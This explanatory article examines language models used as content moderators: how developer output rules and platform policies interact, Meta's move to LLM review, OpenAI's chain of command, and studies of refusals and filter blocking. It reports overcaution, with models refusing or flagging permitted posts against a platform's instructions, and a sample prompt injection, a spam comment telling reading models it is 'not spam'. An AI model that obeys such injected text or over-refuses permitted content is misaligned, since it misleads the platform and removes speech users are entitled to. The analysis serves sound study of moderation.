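# Language models as content moderators under their own speech rules: how platform policies and developer policies interact

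## How can a language model both enforce speech rules and be subject to them?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, pictures and accounts may stay on a website or app. The company that runs the site publishes its rules, usually under a name such as "community standards" or "content policy". For years, platforms enforced these rules with paid human reviewers and software trained to detect one type of content at a time, such as nudity or spam. They now use large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for a growing share of this work.

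The developer of a language model sets rules for what it may write, trains it to follow them and adds filters. When a platform asks the model about a user's post, the model works under two sets of rules. The platform rules cover what the site lets its users post, and the output rules cover what the developer lets the model say or help with. The two sets overlap but differ. For example, a homework forum for children may ban swearing that a chatbot is allowed to use, and a history site may host, as a historical document, a racist speech that a chatbot would decline to write.

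A language model can enforce speech rules while being subject to them, just as a human moderator can review threats without being allowed to send them. The difficulty with a model is that much the same training shapes how it speaks and how it judges speech, so its habits in one role may affect the other.

### A post on its way through moderation

A woman might post a screenshot of a threatening message from a stranger to warn other people about him. The screenshot contains a threat, but she is not making one.

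An automatic screen checks the post first. It has to be fast and cheap to run because it checks nearly everything. The small social network Bluesky publishes the code for its screen, which *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes. A classifier from the company Hive scores images for several kinds of harmful content, and a set of open rules uses thresholds to turn the scores into labels. Such screens are good at catching repeated content but poor at detecting small differences. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading health headline that the software can already recognize. A screenshot of the headline should also come down, but a nearly identical image should stay up if two changed words make the headline true.

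The next step can use a *moderator model*, a language model that receives a stated policy and a piece of content and returns a *verdict* on whether the content violates the policy and, if so, under which rule. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wrote in January 2025 that it had begun using language models for "a second opinion" on some content before acting, as Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* notes. The correct verdict on the screenshot would be "permitted" under most rules against threats, but a model that reacts to the words alone will get it wrong.

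The verdict affects the post only when the platform acts on it. At Meta, one model predicts whether content is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system deletes it, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Bluesky attaches a default action to each label. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), "hide" removes the post from a user's feeds, "warn" puts a notice in front of it, and "ignore" shows a badge and leaves the post in plain view. A wrong label may therefore keep the woman's post from her whole audience or hardly affect who sees it.

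People handle part of what remains. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), each reviewer works through a queue of posts, and harder cases go to reviewers who know the language or subject, then to policy specialists. Reviewers sometimes get extra context, for instance on a slur that some people use as abuse but others use proudly about themselves.

The last step is the appeal. In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant that helps users see why a post was removed, what their appeal options are and how an appeal is progressing (Meta, 2026), so the woman may discuss one AI system's decision with another. Under Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta also promises an appeal for a single removed post, but does not promise that a person will review it.

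### A request on its way through a chatbot

When a writer asks a chatbot for a threatening letter from a villain in a novel, up to three controls apply before the writer receives a reply.

An input filter is often a *guard model*, which is trained to screen what goes into and comes out of AI systems for a list of harms. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a guard model that outside developers can use for free, and lists thirteen categories of harm. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In OpenAI's example, it gave a frame from a war film 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flagged the frame only for violence. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic blocks.

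The chatbot's training also affects whether it writes the letter, writes a milder one, or declines, which is called a *refusal*. OpenAI's reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI teaches them the text of its safety policies and trains them to reason about what those policies allow, a method it calls deliberative alignment.

The output filter checks what the chatbot has written. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage version for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out content that might belong to the subject, and a slower reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, then classifies it against a detailed scheme. For images and for video from its Sora 2 generator, OpenAI runs these checks during generation and can block the output before it is finished. In some launches up to October 2025, safety reasoning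 used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

Output filters can act too late and can flag harmless replies. When an application streams a reply word by word, OpenAI's guard model returns its scores only after the reply is complete, when the user may have already read it. The guard can also flag a refusal that names the harmful thing, because it contains the harmful words, and the woman's screenshot could be flagged for the same reason.

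### Three roles for one model

A language model can have three roles in these two systems. As a moderator, it applies platform rules to users' posts. As a speaker, it is subject to output rules on what it writes. As a judge, it applies a set of rules to its own or another model's answer.

The two roles can conflict within a single task, because a moderator model that gives reasons for its verdict is also producing speech. If the platform asks it to quote the passage that breaks the rule, and the passage is a slur or a recipe for a poison, the model may refuse because of the rules on its own output. The platform then has no verdict, so engineers have to decide in advance whether to remove the post, leave it up or send it to a person. The model's developer sets the order of priority that determines which instruction prevails. OpenAI calls its order the chain of command.

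One model can do all three jobs mainly because they are the same operation for the machine. A language model takes in text and produces more text, whether that is a moderation label such as "violating, rule 3" or a letter from a fictional villain. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine its behaviour, serve equally well for both. It is also far cheaper for a company that has already trained a capable general model to adapt it to moderation than to build another from nothing.

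Training also connects the two roles. OpenAI built Safety Reasoner by giving a model policy-labelling tasks and rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. It then released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open version of the same approach, which it made by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models. OpenAI's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists uses that include filtering the inputs and outputs of language models and labelling online content, so a chatbot company and a forum could run the same model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) advises against using it as a chatbot, but OpenAI tested how it behaves in chat because anyone who downloads it can use it that way.

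The model that moderates and the model that is subject to speech rules have identical weights only where a platform gives a general model a moderation prompt without training it further. Extra training changes some of the weights, and a model trained for moderation can outperform a strong general model, though the ranking depends on the test. On OpenAI's internal test, which counted an answer as right only if it was right under every one of several policies, the small gpt-oss-safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model. On ToxicChat, a public set of questions that users had put to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking did marginally better.

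### Rules in the training data or rules in the prompt

Engineers train older moderation classifiers on thousands of examples that people have labelled under the platform's policy. The classifier learns to separate content that breaks the policy from content that doesn't, but it is never given the policy itself. Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity and is now being retired, works this way. If the platform changes a rule, people have to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

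*Policy-as-prompt* means giving the model the written policy as an instruction, so a moderator can change a rule by editing the text. In OpenAI's example, a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating writes down what counts as discussing a cheat, attaches a post and asks the model to classify it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a basic prompt with only the policy text and a fuller one that adds examples of violating and permitted posts. In the software Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message, the standing instruction that the model receives before the content. A short addition makes the reply end in either VIOLATION or SAFE.

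OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy text, and that the model's reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run easily on everything a platform carries. So a faster filter that needs less computing power usually screens content first, and a slower model reads only what the filter flags.

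A more basic objection is that a written policy leaves out some of what moderators need to apply it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and that communities settle what their rules mean through deliberation and appeals as well as through the text. The case of the reviewers who needed a note on who may use which slur supports this argument. If the argument is right, a model can follow the written policy exactly and still give verdicts that the community would reject.

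### How to score a moderator

To find out how good a moderator model is, someone needs *reference labels*, human decisions on a fixed set of items. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 posts and found 50 that break the rules. The model then gives its verdicts on the same posts:

| | People: violating | People: permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Model: violating | 40 | 20 |
| Model: permitted | 10 | 930 |

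*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that violate the rules. The model flagged 60 posts and was right about 40, so its precision is 67%. *Recall* is the share of violating posts that the model flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of permitted posts that the model wrongly flagged, here 20 of 950, or about 2%. Those same 20 posts make up a third of all the posts it flagged. When violations are rare, the false-positive rate can be low even if a large share of the flagged posts are permitted.

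Simple agreement is even more misleading. The model and the people agree on 970 of the 1,000 posts, or 97%, but a model that never flagged anything would agree with them on 950. *Kappa* corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often the model and the people each label posts "violating", and divides the result by its largest possible value. Chance agreement in the table is 89.6%, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.71. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance, which is the score of a model that never flags anything.

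All four measures use the human labels as the correct answers, so a model may score lower when it labels a disputed post the way a minority of people would.

### Meta's move to language-model review

These quantities now matter at the scale of Meta, which says its technology and reviewers act on millions of pieces of content every day. In March 2026 Meta announced that "over the next few years" it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are based on large language models and named the consulting firm Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators. The platform rules would not change. Meta wrote that each system would take over only after it consistently outperformed existing methods, and that it compares the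 systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. In one early test the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, which planned to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. These are shares of the work that used to go to people, and exclude what automatic screens had already handled. Insiders told the newspaper that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure their performance, which Meta denied. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*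 both summarise the story.

According to the same reporting, Meta had been moderating with Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Before the switch, a model subject to Google's output rules was applying Meta's platform rules. Muse Spark also powers the Meta AI assistant, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), so the same model family now talks to Meta's users and moderates their content.

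In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts further staff complaints that the Guardian published in November. Employees described "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and systems that miss nuance, especially outside English. They also said users now find it harder to get wrong decisions corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations.

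Both of Meta's figures are relative, and Meta has not published the rates behind them. If human reviewers removed 1,000 posts and were right about 900, an AI with 13% fewer wrong removals and 10% more right ones would make 87 wrong removals and 990 right ones, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. If the humans had been right about only 700, the same percentages would raise precision from 70% to about 75%. These calculations assume that "mistakes" means wrong removals, which Meta did not make clear. Meta also did not say which policies and languages the tests covered, who supplied the reference labels, or whether the human reviewers were contractors or its best reviewers. Both figures had already appeared in the June coverage, so November's "latest tests" either produced exactly the same results as the earlier tests or were the same tests.

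The staff accounts also do not include error rates, and an employee who sees wrongful removals every day cannot tell from that how common they are. Both sides may be right, because results could improve on average across all languages while getting worse in some, and staff report the most trouble in languages other than English. Meta says its systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure does not measure accuracy in any of those languages.

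Meta does publish some absolute figures for precision, which its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people re-label a sample of the content Meta has acted on to produce these figures. The choice of measure matters a lot. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten was wrong, but Meta wrongly removed less than one in every thousand pieces of content that users produced. The second figure is close to a false-positive rate, since almost everything people post is permitted.

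Both numbers combine the decisions of language models with those of people or older software, so neither can settle the argument with the staff. The overall precision also depends heavily on spam. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter and on fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, so decisions about threats, like the one on the woman's screenshot, have little effect on the overall figure.

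Meta gives no recall figure in these reports. The closest measure is prevalence, its estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules. For adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. This is the best public sign that the new systems catch more, but part of the fall could come from a change in how Meta measures prevalence. Meta announced in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that AI tools would help measure it in later reports. The March report also mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period", but Meta did not give the dates or the number of posts.

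## Which rules win when the platform's and the developer's conflict?

The developer's rules win. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of the business using its model, then those of the business's users. A forum that moderates with an OpenAI model therefore cannot override OpenAI's rules.

The two sets of rules conflict less often than this ranking suggests, because the developer's output rules mostly cover what a model writes, while a moderator model judges what others have written. An OpenAI model is not allowed to write a recipe for a nerve agent, but it can label one as a violation. Conflicts arise mainly when a platform permits speech that the developer discourages, such as erotica on an adult site. The model might then flag posts that the platform allows.

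### The order of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, assigns every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Example in moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override | Never produce sexual content involving minors |
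| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or messages it adds to a conversation | Extra limits for teenage users |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | A gaming forum's policy on cheating |
| User | The person who uses the business's product | A moderator's request for a longer explanation |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context alone can change | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Quoted text, images, files and results from tools | The post under review |

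OpenAI calls the third level "developer," meaning the business that builds on the model, such as the forum, not OpenAI itself.

This is the order as of October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, questions with false premises and a model's honesty about its limits. OpenAI also made small edits that it did not list, but it announced no change to the order of authority or the categories of disallowed content.

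Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should gather every instruction in the spec and in the unquoted text of the conversation. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with a higher level, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake, and follow the rest. An instruction that conflicts with the evident purpose of a higher rule should be dropped even if it doesn't conflict with the rule's wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full. When a user asks for the full text of a story, the model should decline and offer a summary, because a business cannot override OpenAI's rule on authors' rights.

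If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. That default suits an assistant better than a moderator, because the platform still has to decide what to do with the post.

Businesses have wide latitude to set rules below the root and system levels. OpenAI lets them restrict users more tightly than it would itself, and trusts that those who go too far will lose out to competitors. A platform's written policy normally applies at this level, so a children's forum can ban mild swearing without conflicting with OpenAI's rules.

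### The post under review has no authority

A user's post can contain instructions too. In an example from OpenAI, a model filters spam from the comments on a blog post. One comment promotes a cryptocurrency called Pugcoin and includes a note to any language model reading it that the comment is "definitely not spam". The model should still answer that it is spam. The comment is given to the model in quotation marks, and the model should treat quoted text as information to assess, even when it contains instructions.

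For this to work, the platform has to mark the post clearly. OpenAI advises businesses to put outside text in a special block for untrusted text or in a structured format such as JSON or XML, because it can otherwise be very hard for a model to tell the business's instructions from the post's. Images have no authority either, so the words in the woman's screenshot of a threat are also data. The protection is weaker when a post arrives as an ordinary user message without quotation marks, because its text then has a user's authority. That is still below the authority of the platform's policy, but the model has to guess which parts to treat as a quotation.

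Anthropic's *Content moderation* is a guide for businesses that want to moderate with the company's Claude models. Its sample code sends Claude the policy and the post in a single user message, with a pair of tags marking where the post begins and ends.

### Judging text and producing it

OpenAI's rules on disallowed content apply to what a model generates. A model can label text "violating, rule 3" without breaking those rules, because the label contains none of the disallowed content. OpenAI's own filters rely on this when they classify text about biology and self-harm that a chatbot may not be allowed to write.

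Translating, summarising or rewriting a post is a less clear case, because the model produces new text but the person asking already has the content. OpenAI calls these tasks transformations and handles them separately for each of its three categories.

| Category | Examples | Writing it from scratch | Transforming text that the user supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | Never |
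| Restricted | Detailed steps for making weapons or drugs, private personal data | No, even for historical or educational purposes | Allowed in specific cases |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore | Allowed in some contexts, such as medicine or history | Allowed |

These categories matter when a platform wants more than a label. If a post contains a recipe for methamphetamine, the model can label it and quote the offending line to a reviewer, because the platform already has that text. Explaining why the recipe would work, or what step it leaves out, would add new information of the kind OpenAI restricts. If a post sexualises a child, the model can label it and give a factual reason, but it cannot translate the post for a reviewer who does not read the language, because OpenAI treats prohibited content in another language, in code or spelled backwards as the same content.

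Some rules in the Model Spec also weigh against a moderator model applying its own standards. One root rule forbids models from adopting their own goals, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". OpenAI's examples are whistleblowing and vigilantism, but the description also fits a model that flags a permitted post for being distasteful. Another root rule forbids models from avoiding or censoring topics in ways that, repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life, and a model that moderates a large platform works at that scale.

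All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the models it has in use do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Four combinations of rules

A platform can permit or forbid a post, and the developer's rules can allow the model to write the same thing or discourage it from doing so, which makes four combinations. Three of the examples below are sample comments from Anthropic's guide.

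| | The model may write it | The developer forbids or discourages writing it |
|---|---|---|
| **The platform permits it** | "The main actor really killed it!" in a film review | An explicit story on an adult site |
| **The platform forbids it** | "It is a great time to invest in gold!" on a site that bans financial advice | "Delete this post now or you better hide", followed by a threat to the reader's family |

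The film review only tests whether the model understands the language, since it has to recognise "killed it" as praise.

The comment about gold shows a platform's policy working as it should. Anthropic reports that Claude passes the comment when the prompt only lists "Specialized Advice" among the unsafe categories, but flags it when the prompt adds a definition that mentions guidance on investments. The developer has no objection to the comment, and the platform can enforce a stricter rule by defining the category more fully.

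The threat breaks both the platform's rules and the developer's, so a model that confuses the two still gives the right verdict. A platform could therefore test a moderator model on a thousand such threats, find every verdict correct, and still not know whose rules the model had applied.

The explicit story is the hard case because the adult site requires less caution than the model learned in training. The correct verdict is "permitted", and no written output rule forbids that verdict, since it contains nothing explicit. But the training that taught the model not to write such stories may also have taught it to classify them as violations, even on platforms that allow them. With the comment about gold, a model could make the opposite mistake and permit something that only the platform bans. That mistake is easier to correct because the platform requires more caution, and nothing in the model's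 training discourages that.

Erotica is the obvious example of speech that a platform may permit and a chatbot would hesitate to produce, but there are many others. Members of a support group for people with eating disorders may describe exactly what they did to lose weight, and a news archive may hold photographs of a massacre. Both platforms have good reasons to permit this material, and wrongly removing it hurts the people they exist for.

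### Anthropic's warning to adult sites

In a Chinese version of its moderation guide from October 2025, Anthropic warned customers that Claude may flag content that seems particularly dangerous under Anthropic's usage policy, whatever the prompt tells it. The guide attributes this to Anthropic training all Claude models to be honest, helpful and harmless. In the guide's example, an adult site wants to let its users post explicit material, but Claude may still flag such posts even though the prompt tells it not to.

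Anthropic gave no figures for how often this happens. Its example is also odd, because explicit material that adults post for other adults is not "particularly dangerous" in any ordinary sense. If Claude flags such material against instructions, the training affects content well beyond the dangerous material that would justify it.

A copy of the English guide from November 2026 is missing the whole list of reasons for choosing Claude, including the warning that used to appear in it, although the sentence introducing the list is still there. The list may have dropped out when the page was saved, so its absence is no evidence that Anthropic has withdrawn the warning or fixed the problem.

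In the 2025 guide, Anthropic advised businesses to read its usage policy before building a moderation system. The current *Usage Policy* bans generating sexually explicit content, which covers depicting sex acts, writing about fetishes and holding erotic chats. It does not list sorting other people's posts, and Anthropic states that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry. The policy therefore appears to let an adult site moderate with Claude. But the site would not learn from reading it that Claude's training may stop the model from moderating properly.

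### Limits on moderation itself

A usage policy covers what customers do with a model as well as what the model writes, so a customer can break it even when the model's output contains nothing objectionable. For example, Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to analyse or identify content for censorship on behalf of a government. A government censorship office would violate this rule even if it only had Claude label posts "remove" or "keep".

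Anthropic adds that it allows content moderation unless it serves one of the banned purposes. A forum that enforces its own rules is clearly permitted. The case is less clear when a government gives a platform a list of forbidden topics and the platform uses Claude to find matching posts. The platform might be following local law or helping the government censor, and Anthropic's wording does not settle which. Anthropic may also sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it considers the safeguards adequate.

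Other clauses also affect ordinary moderation teams. Anthropic forbids using its models to score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent, which could apply to a platform that rates users on their posting history. It also forbids training another AI model on Claude's outputs without permission. Platforms often save money by having a large model label posts and training a small, cheap classifier on the labels, but they need Anthropic's permission to do this with Claude.

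Anthropic's policy lets platforms decide whether a person reviews an AI's recommendation to remove a post. It requires a qualified person to check AI recommendations in eleven areas, including credit, housing and employment, but removing posts is not one of them.

OpenAI words its limits more broadly. Its "red lines" include persecution, mass surveillance and the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". As of November 2025, its *Usage policies* forbid customers to interfere with people's exercise of their human rights. A government that used a model to search for criticism of its leaders would probably break these rules, but the wording is too general for a platform to determine whether it may comply with a particular removal order.

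Anthropic enforces its policy by monitoring how customers use its models, and it can warn, slow down or cut off an account. It also runs safeguards that block some outputs in real time, but says a block does not by itself mean the customer broke a rule. Moderation teams may need that reassurance because they constantly send models their users' worst posts.

### Refusals by maker, topic and language

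The written rules give only a rough idea of what models decline to discuss. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They wrote 1,118 sensitive statements and questions, translated them into 13 languages and gave a selection to 15 models from ten companies. They also tested how location affects the eight models offered as online services, connecting to DeepSeek from 12 countries and to each of the others from eight or nine. Most of the models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

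The researchers told each model to respond to a statement and did not ask whether a post broke a policy. The study therefore shows how much the rules on what a model may say vary between models, but not how far those rules alter moderation verdicts.

Across more than 700,000 replies, the researchers counted outright refusals and what they call soft moderation: evasive or partial answers, heavy disclaimers, changes of subject and false information. The models refused outright most often on sexual content, about 22% of the time, compared with 9% for hate speech. With soft moderation included, the figures were 42% for sexual content, 53% for hate speech, 17% for politics, 13% for religion and 70% for generally unsafe requests, such as how to build a bomb.

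The refusal figures are more reliable than the soft moderation figures. When a model disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society, the researchers counted that as soft moderation, although many people would call it a straight answer. The soft moderation rate also depended on the software used to classify the replies. The researchers' own classifier found soft moderation in 54% of them, while Gemini and ChatGPT found it in about 16%. Two people checked more than 12,000 of the classifications by hand and judged the researchers' classifier correct in 91% of cases.

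The overall rate varied widely between models, from 21% for GPT-4.1 to 38% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On statements about sexuality chosen for Germany, the rates were 7% for GPT-4.1 and 54% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If such differences carried over to verdicts, an adult site could get very different results from two models applying the same written policy.

The country where a company is based also mattered, mainly on topics that are sensitive there. On statements about China, DeepSeek's online service refused or softened its answers 47% of the time, compared with 20% for the other online models. On Chinese religious topics, it did so 41% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-4o-mini.

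Language made a smaller difference. The combined rate was 34% for prompts in Zulu, 28% in German and 22% in Portuguese. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on too little Zulu to judge what is acceptable and so respond more cautiously, but they did not test this. Among locations, the rate was highest when they connected from Russia, at 33% against an average of 30%. Only three of the eight online models were available there, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the strictest in the study, so the mix of models may explain the result better than the location does.

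A few of the replies show how output rules could affect a verdict even when the model only judges posts. When asked about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, denied that there had ever been re-education camps in Xinjiang. If a platform that bans misinformation used this model to judge a post describing the camps, the model could apply the platform's rule as written and still flag a true post because the model has the facts wrong.

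### A policy prompt as one instruction among several

Anna Neumann and colleagues point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that models give the developer's prompts priority over those of the businesses and users further down. They therefore expect a platform's moderation instructions to take effect only where these agree with the layers above. A platform that believes it is laying down firm rules is only "adding one instruction to a possibly unaligned hierarchy".

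OpenAI's own documents support the premise and strengthen it. OpenAI can add system messages to a conversation without the platform knowing, and the public Model Spec may not include every detail of the rules, so a platform may be unable to check its policy for conflicts with all the instructions the model receives.

That conclusion is too broad for plain verdicts, though. A higher instruction overrides a lower one only when the two conflict. A model can obey both "do not write erotica" and "label erotica as permitted", so it doesn't matter which ranks higher. If no higher instruction defines what counts as a violation on the site, the platform's policy is the only instruction on the question. In principle, an adult site therefore has as much control over its verdicts as a children's forum does.

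The argument that the platform's prompt is subordinate to the developer's rules is much stronger for tasks other than the verdict itself. OpenAI's rules override a platform's instructions to translate prohibited posts or to write explanations that add dangerous detail. Anthropic's rules likewise override a customer's instructions for Claude to find posts for a government to censor. Better wording in the prompt will not change this.

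Anthropic's warning about adult sites points to a problem that a ranking of prompts does not explain. The site's instruction fails there because of how the model was trained, even if no higher-ranked instruction contradicts it. A platform could write every prompt the model receives and still have this problem.

Lipphardt and colleagues provide some evidence of how much of a developer's influence comes with the model itself. They tested DeepSeek V3 through the company's online service and as a downloaded copy on their own server. The downloaded copy refused 4% of the time and gave soft-moderated answers 23.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% and 26.8% for the online service. The paper's abstract reverses the comparison and describes the downloaded copy as stricter, but the difference is small either way, so most of the caution was already in the weights. The exception was Chinese religious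 topics, where the downloaded copy refused or soft-moderated about 24% of the time and the online service 41%. This suggests that DeepSeek's service adds further restrictions on such subjects. A platform that downloads an open model avoids those added restrictions, but the model keeps the behavior it learned in training unless the platform trains it further.

Neumann and colleagues recommend that anyone who moderates by prompt test how changing the prompt affects the model's judgments, given everything else the model has been told. An adult site could do this by running a few hundred explicit stories through the model twice, once under a policy that forbids them and once under a policy that permits them, and counting how many verdicts change. If the model flags a story both times, the site's policy had no effect on that verdict.

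## Do the developer's rules change the verdicts a model gives?

The developer's rules do at least prevent some verdicts. Models refuse to label certain posts, and vendors' filters block others before the model can answer. Models also disagree widely about which sentences count as hate speech, and several have labelled partisan posts as neutral. The developer's output rules may partly explain both patterns, but the studies that found them compared models that differ in many other ways.

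The model could mishandle the woman's screenshot of a threat in any of these ways. It might refuse to process the threat, leaving the platform without a verdict. It might apply a stricter threshold than the platform's policy and flag the screenshot, even though the policy permits such warnings. Or it might mistake the threat for a neutral remark, and then miss the same threat when the stranger posts it himself.

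A platform can easily count missing verdicts because it receives an apology or an error code instead of a label. If the model shifts its threshold or softens its reading, the label still looks normal, so the platform can find the mistake only by checking verdicts against reference labels.

### Refusals and blocked posts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) had eight open models classify 11,315 tweets as antisemitic or not. Most of their prompts included the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which many governments use. Across five prompts, Gemma 3 12B gave no usable label for 15% of tweets, QwQ 32B for 5%, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B for about 4% each.

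Only some of these failures were refusals. Some replies were "Potentially" or "Ambiguous", and QwQ 32B often reached its answer length limit when the prompt contained the full definition with examples. The wording of the prompt also affected refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 0.07% of the time when the prompt led it through five steps, such as checking whether the author was quoting someone or raising awareness of antisemitism.

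Refusals were much more common in a test with memes. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 487 memes from a public hate-speech test, and it refused 144 of them (30%). They then sent each refused image again without its caption. The model refused 72 and analysed the other 72, so they attributed half of the refusals to the image and half to the text. The evidence for blaming the text is weaker, because they never sent the text alone, and the image and text together may have caused those refusals. One refused meme, which the test's makers had labelled as not hateful, joked about the evolution of Indians since independence in 1947.

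Vendors' filters can block a small share of posts overall but a much larger share of one kind. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), the safety layer of Google's Gemini blocked about 1.1% of inputs. The rate was about 4.8% for nudity and 2.6% for sexually suggestive content, but close to zero for gambling and dangerous challenges. The category rates are rough because the researchers could trace only 23 blocks to a category. Even so, the filter removed some of the harmful videos the audit was meant to count.

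Filters sometimes block material despite its context. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested how well models predict the emotions of people looking at a picture. GPT-4.1 blocked nudity and explicit sex, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked gore, including photographs of predators eating their prey. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of whether models can recognise a mental health crisis, Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter blocked 14 of 600 items as prohibited content. A platform that uses such a model to find users who need help might get no answer about some of them.

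### Rewriting hateful posts politely

Some researchers propose having models rewrite hateful posts in polite language so that platforms don't have to remove them. The task is harmless, but the model has to produce a new version of hateful text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave this task to nine models, using three English collections of toxic posts. The refusal rate ranged from about 3% for Qwen 3 30B on one collection to 32% for Mixtral on another. Replies that rewrote the post but added a lecture also counted as refusals, so the rate of outright refusal was lower.

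The models mostly refused texts that an automatic classifier scored as more toxic than average. Swear words mattered less. In the collection with the highest refusal rates, only about a fifth of the refused posts contained any.

Refusal rates also varied with the target of the hate. For each target, the researchers divided its share of the refusals by its share of all the posts. A result above 1 means the models refused posts about that target disproportionately often.

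| Target of the post | Share of refusals divided by share of posts |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

These ratios do not show that the name of the group caused the refusal, because hateful posts about nationality may be more toxic than those about gender.

Refusals also depended partly on the language of the post. GPT-4o mini refused 11.8% of the posts in one English collection, but only 1.1% when the researchers translated them into Chinese, had the model rewrite them and translated the results back. The meaning stayed roughly the same. Im and colleagues suspect that the models are worse at recognising harmful text in Chinese, which would explain the lower refusal rate.

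### Blocking in current models

Newer models still have this problem, though it varies greatly between them. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test with questions hidden in stories, a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on none. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 also had no trouble, so a model's maker doesn't reliably predict how much its filter will block. The test doesn't involve moderation, so its rates are weak evidence of how often these models would block users' posts.

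Filters can also make failures hard to diagnose. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that the services behind two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, rejected large batches of ordinary encyclopedia text without identifying the offending passage. Kimi K3's filter sometimes passed a prompt that it blocked at other times. The researchers found the triggers by repeatedly splitting the batches, which took 105 requests for one batch of 1,024 texts. A platform that sends posts in batches to save money could lose every verdict in a batch because of a single post.

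Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* that many models, even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, process harmful text when given a harmless task such as translation.

### How missing verdicts distort the results

Researchers often delete refusals before analysing their results. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), for example, models refused to edit some hateful texts, and the researchers removed those cases "to avoid biasing" the results. This made sense because a refusal is not an edited text, but deleting refusals can itself bias the results if the refused texts differ from the rest.

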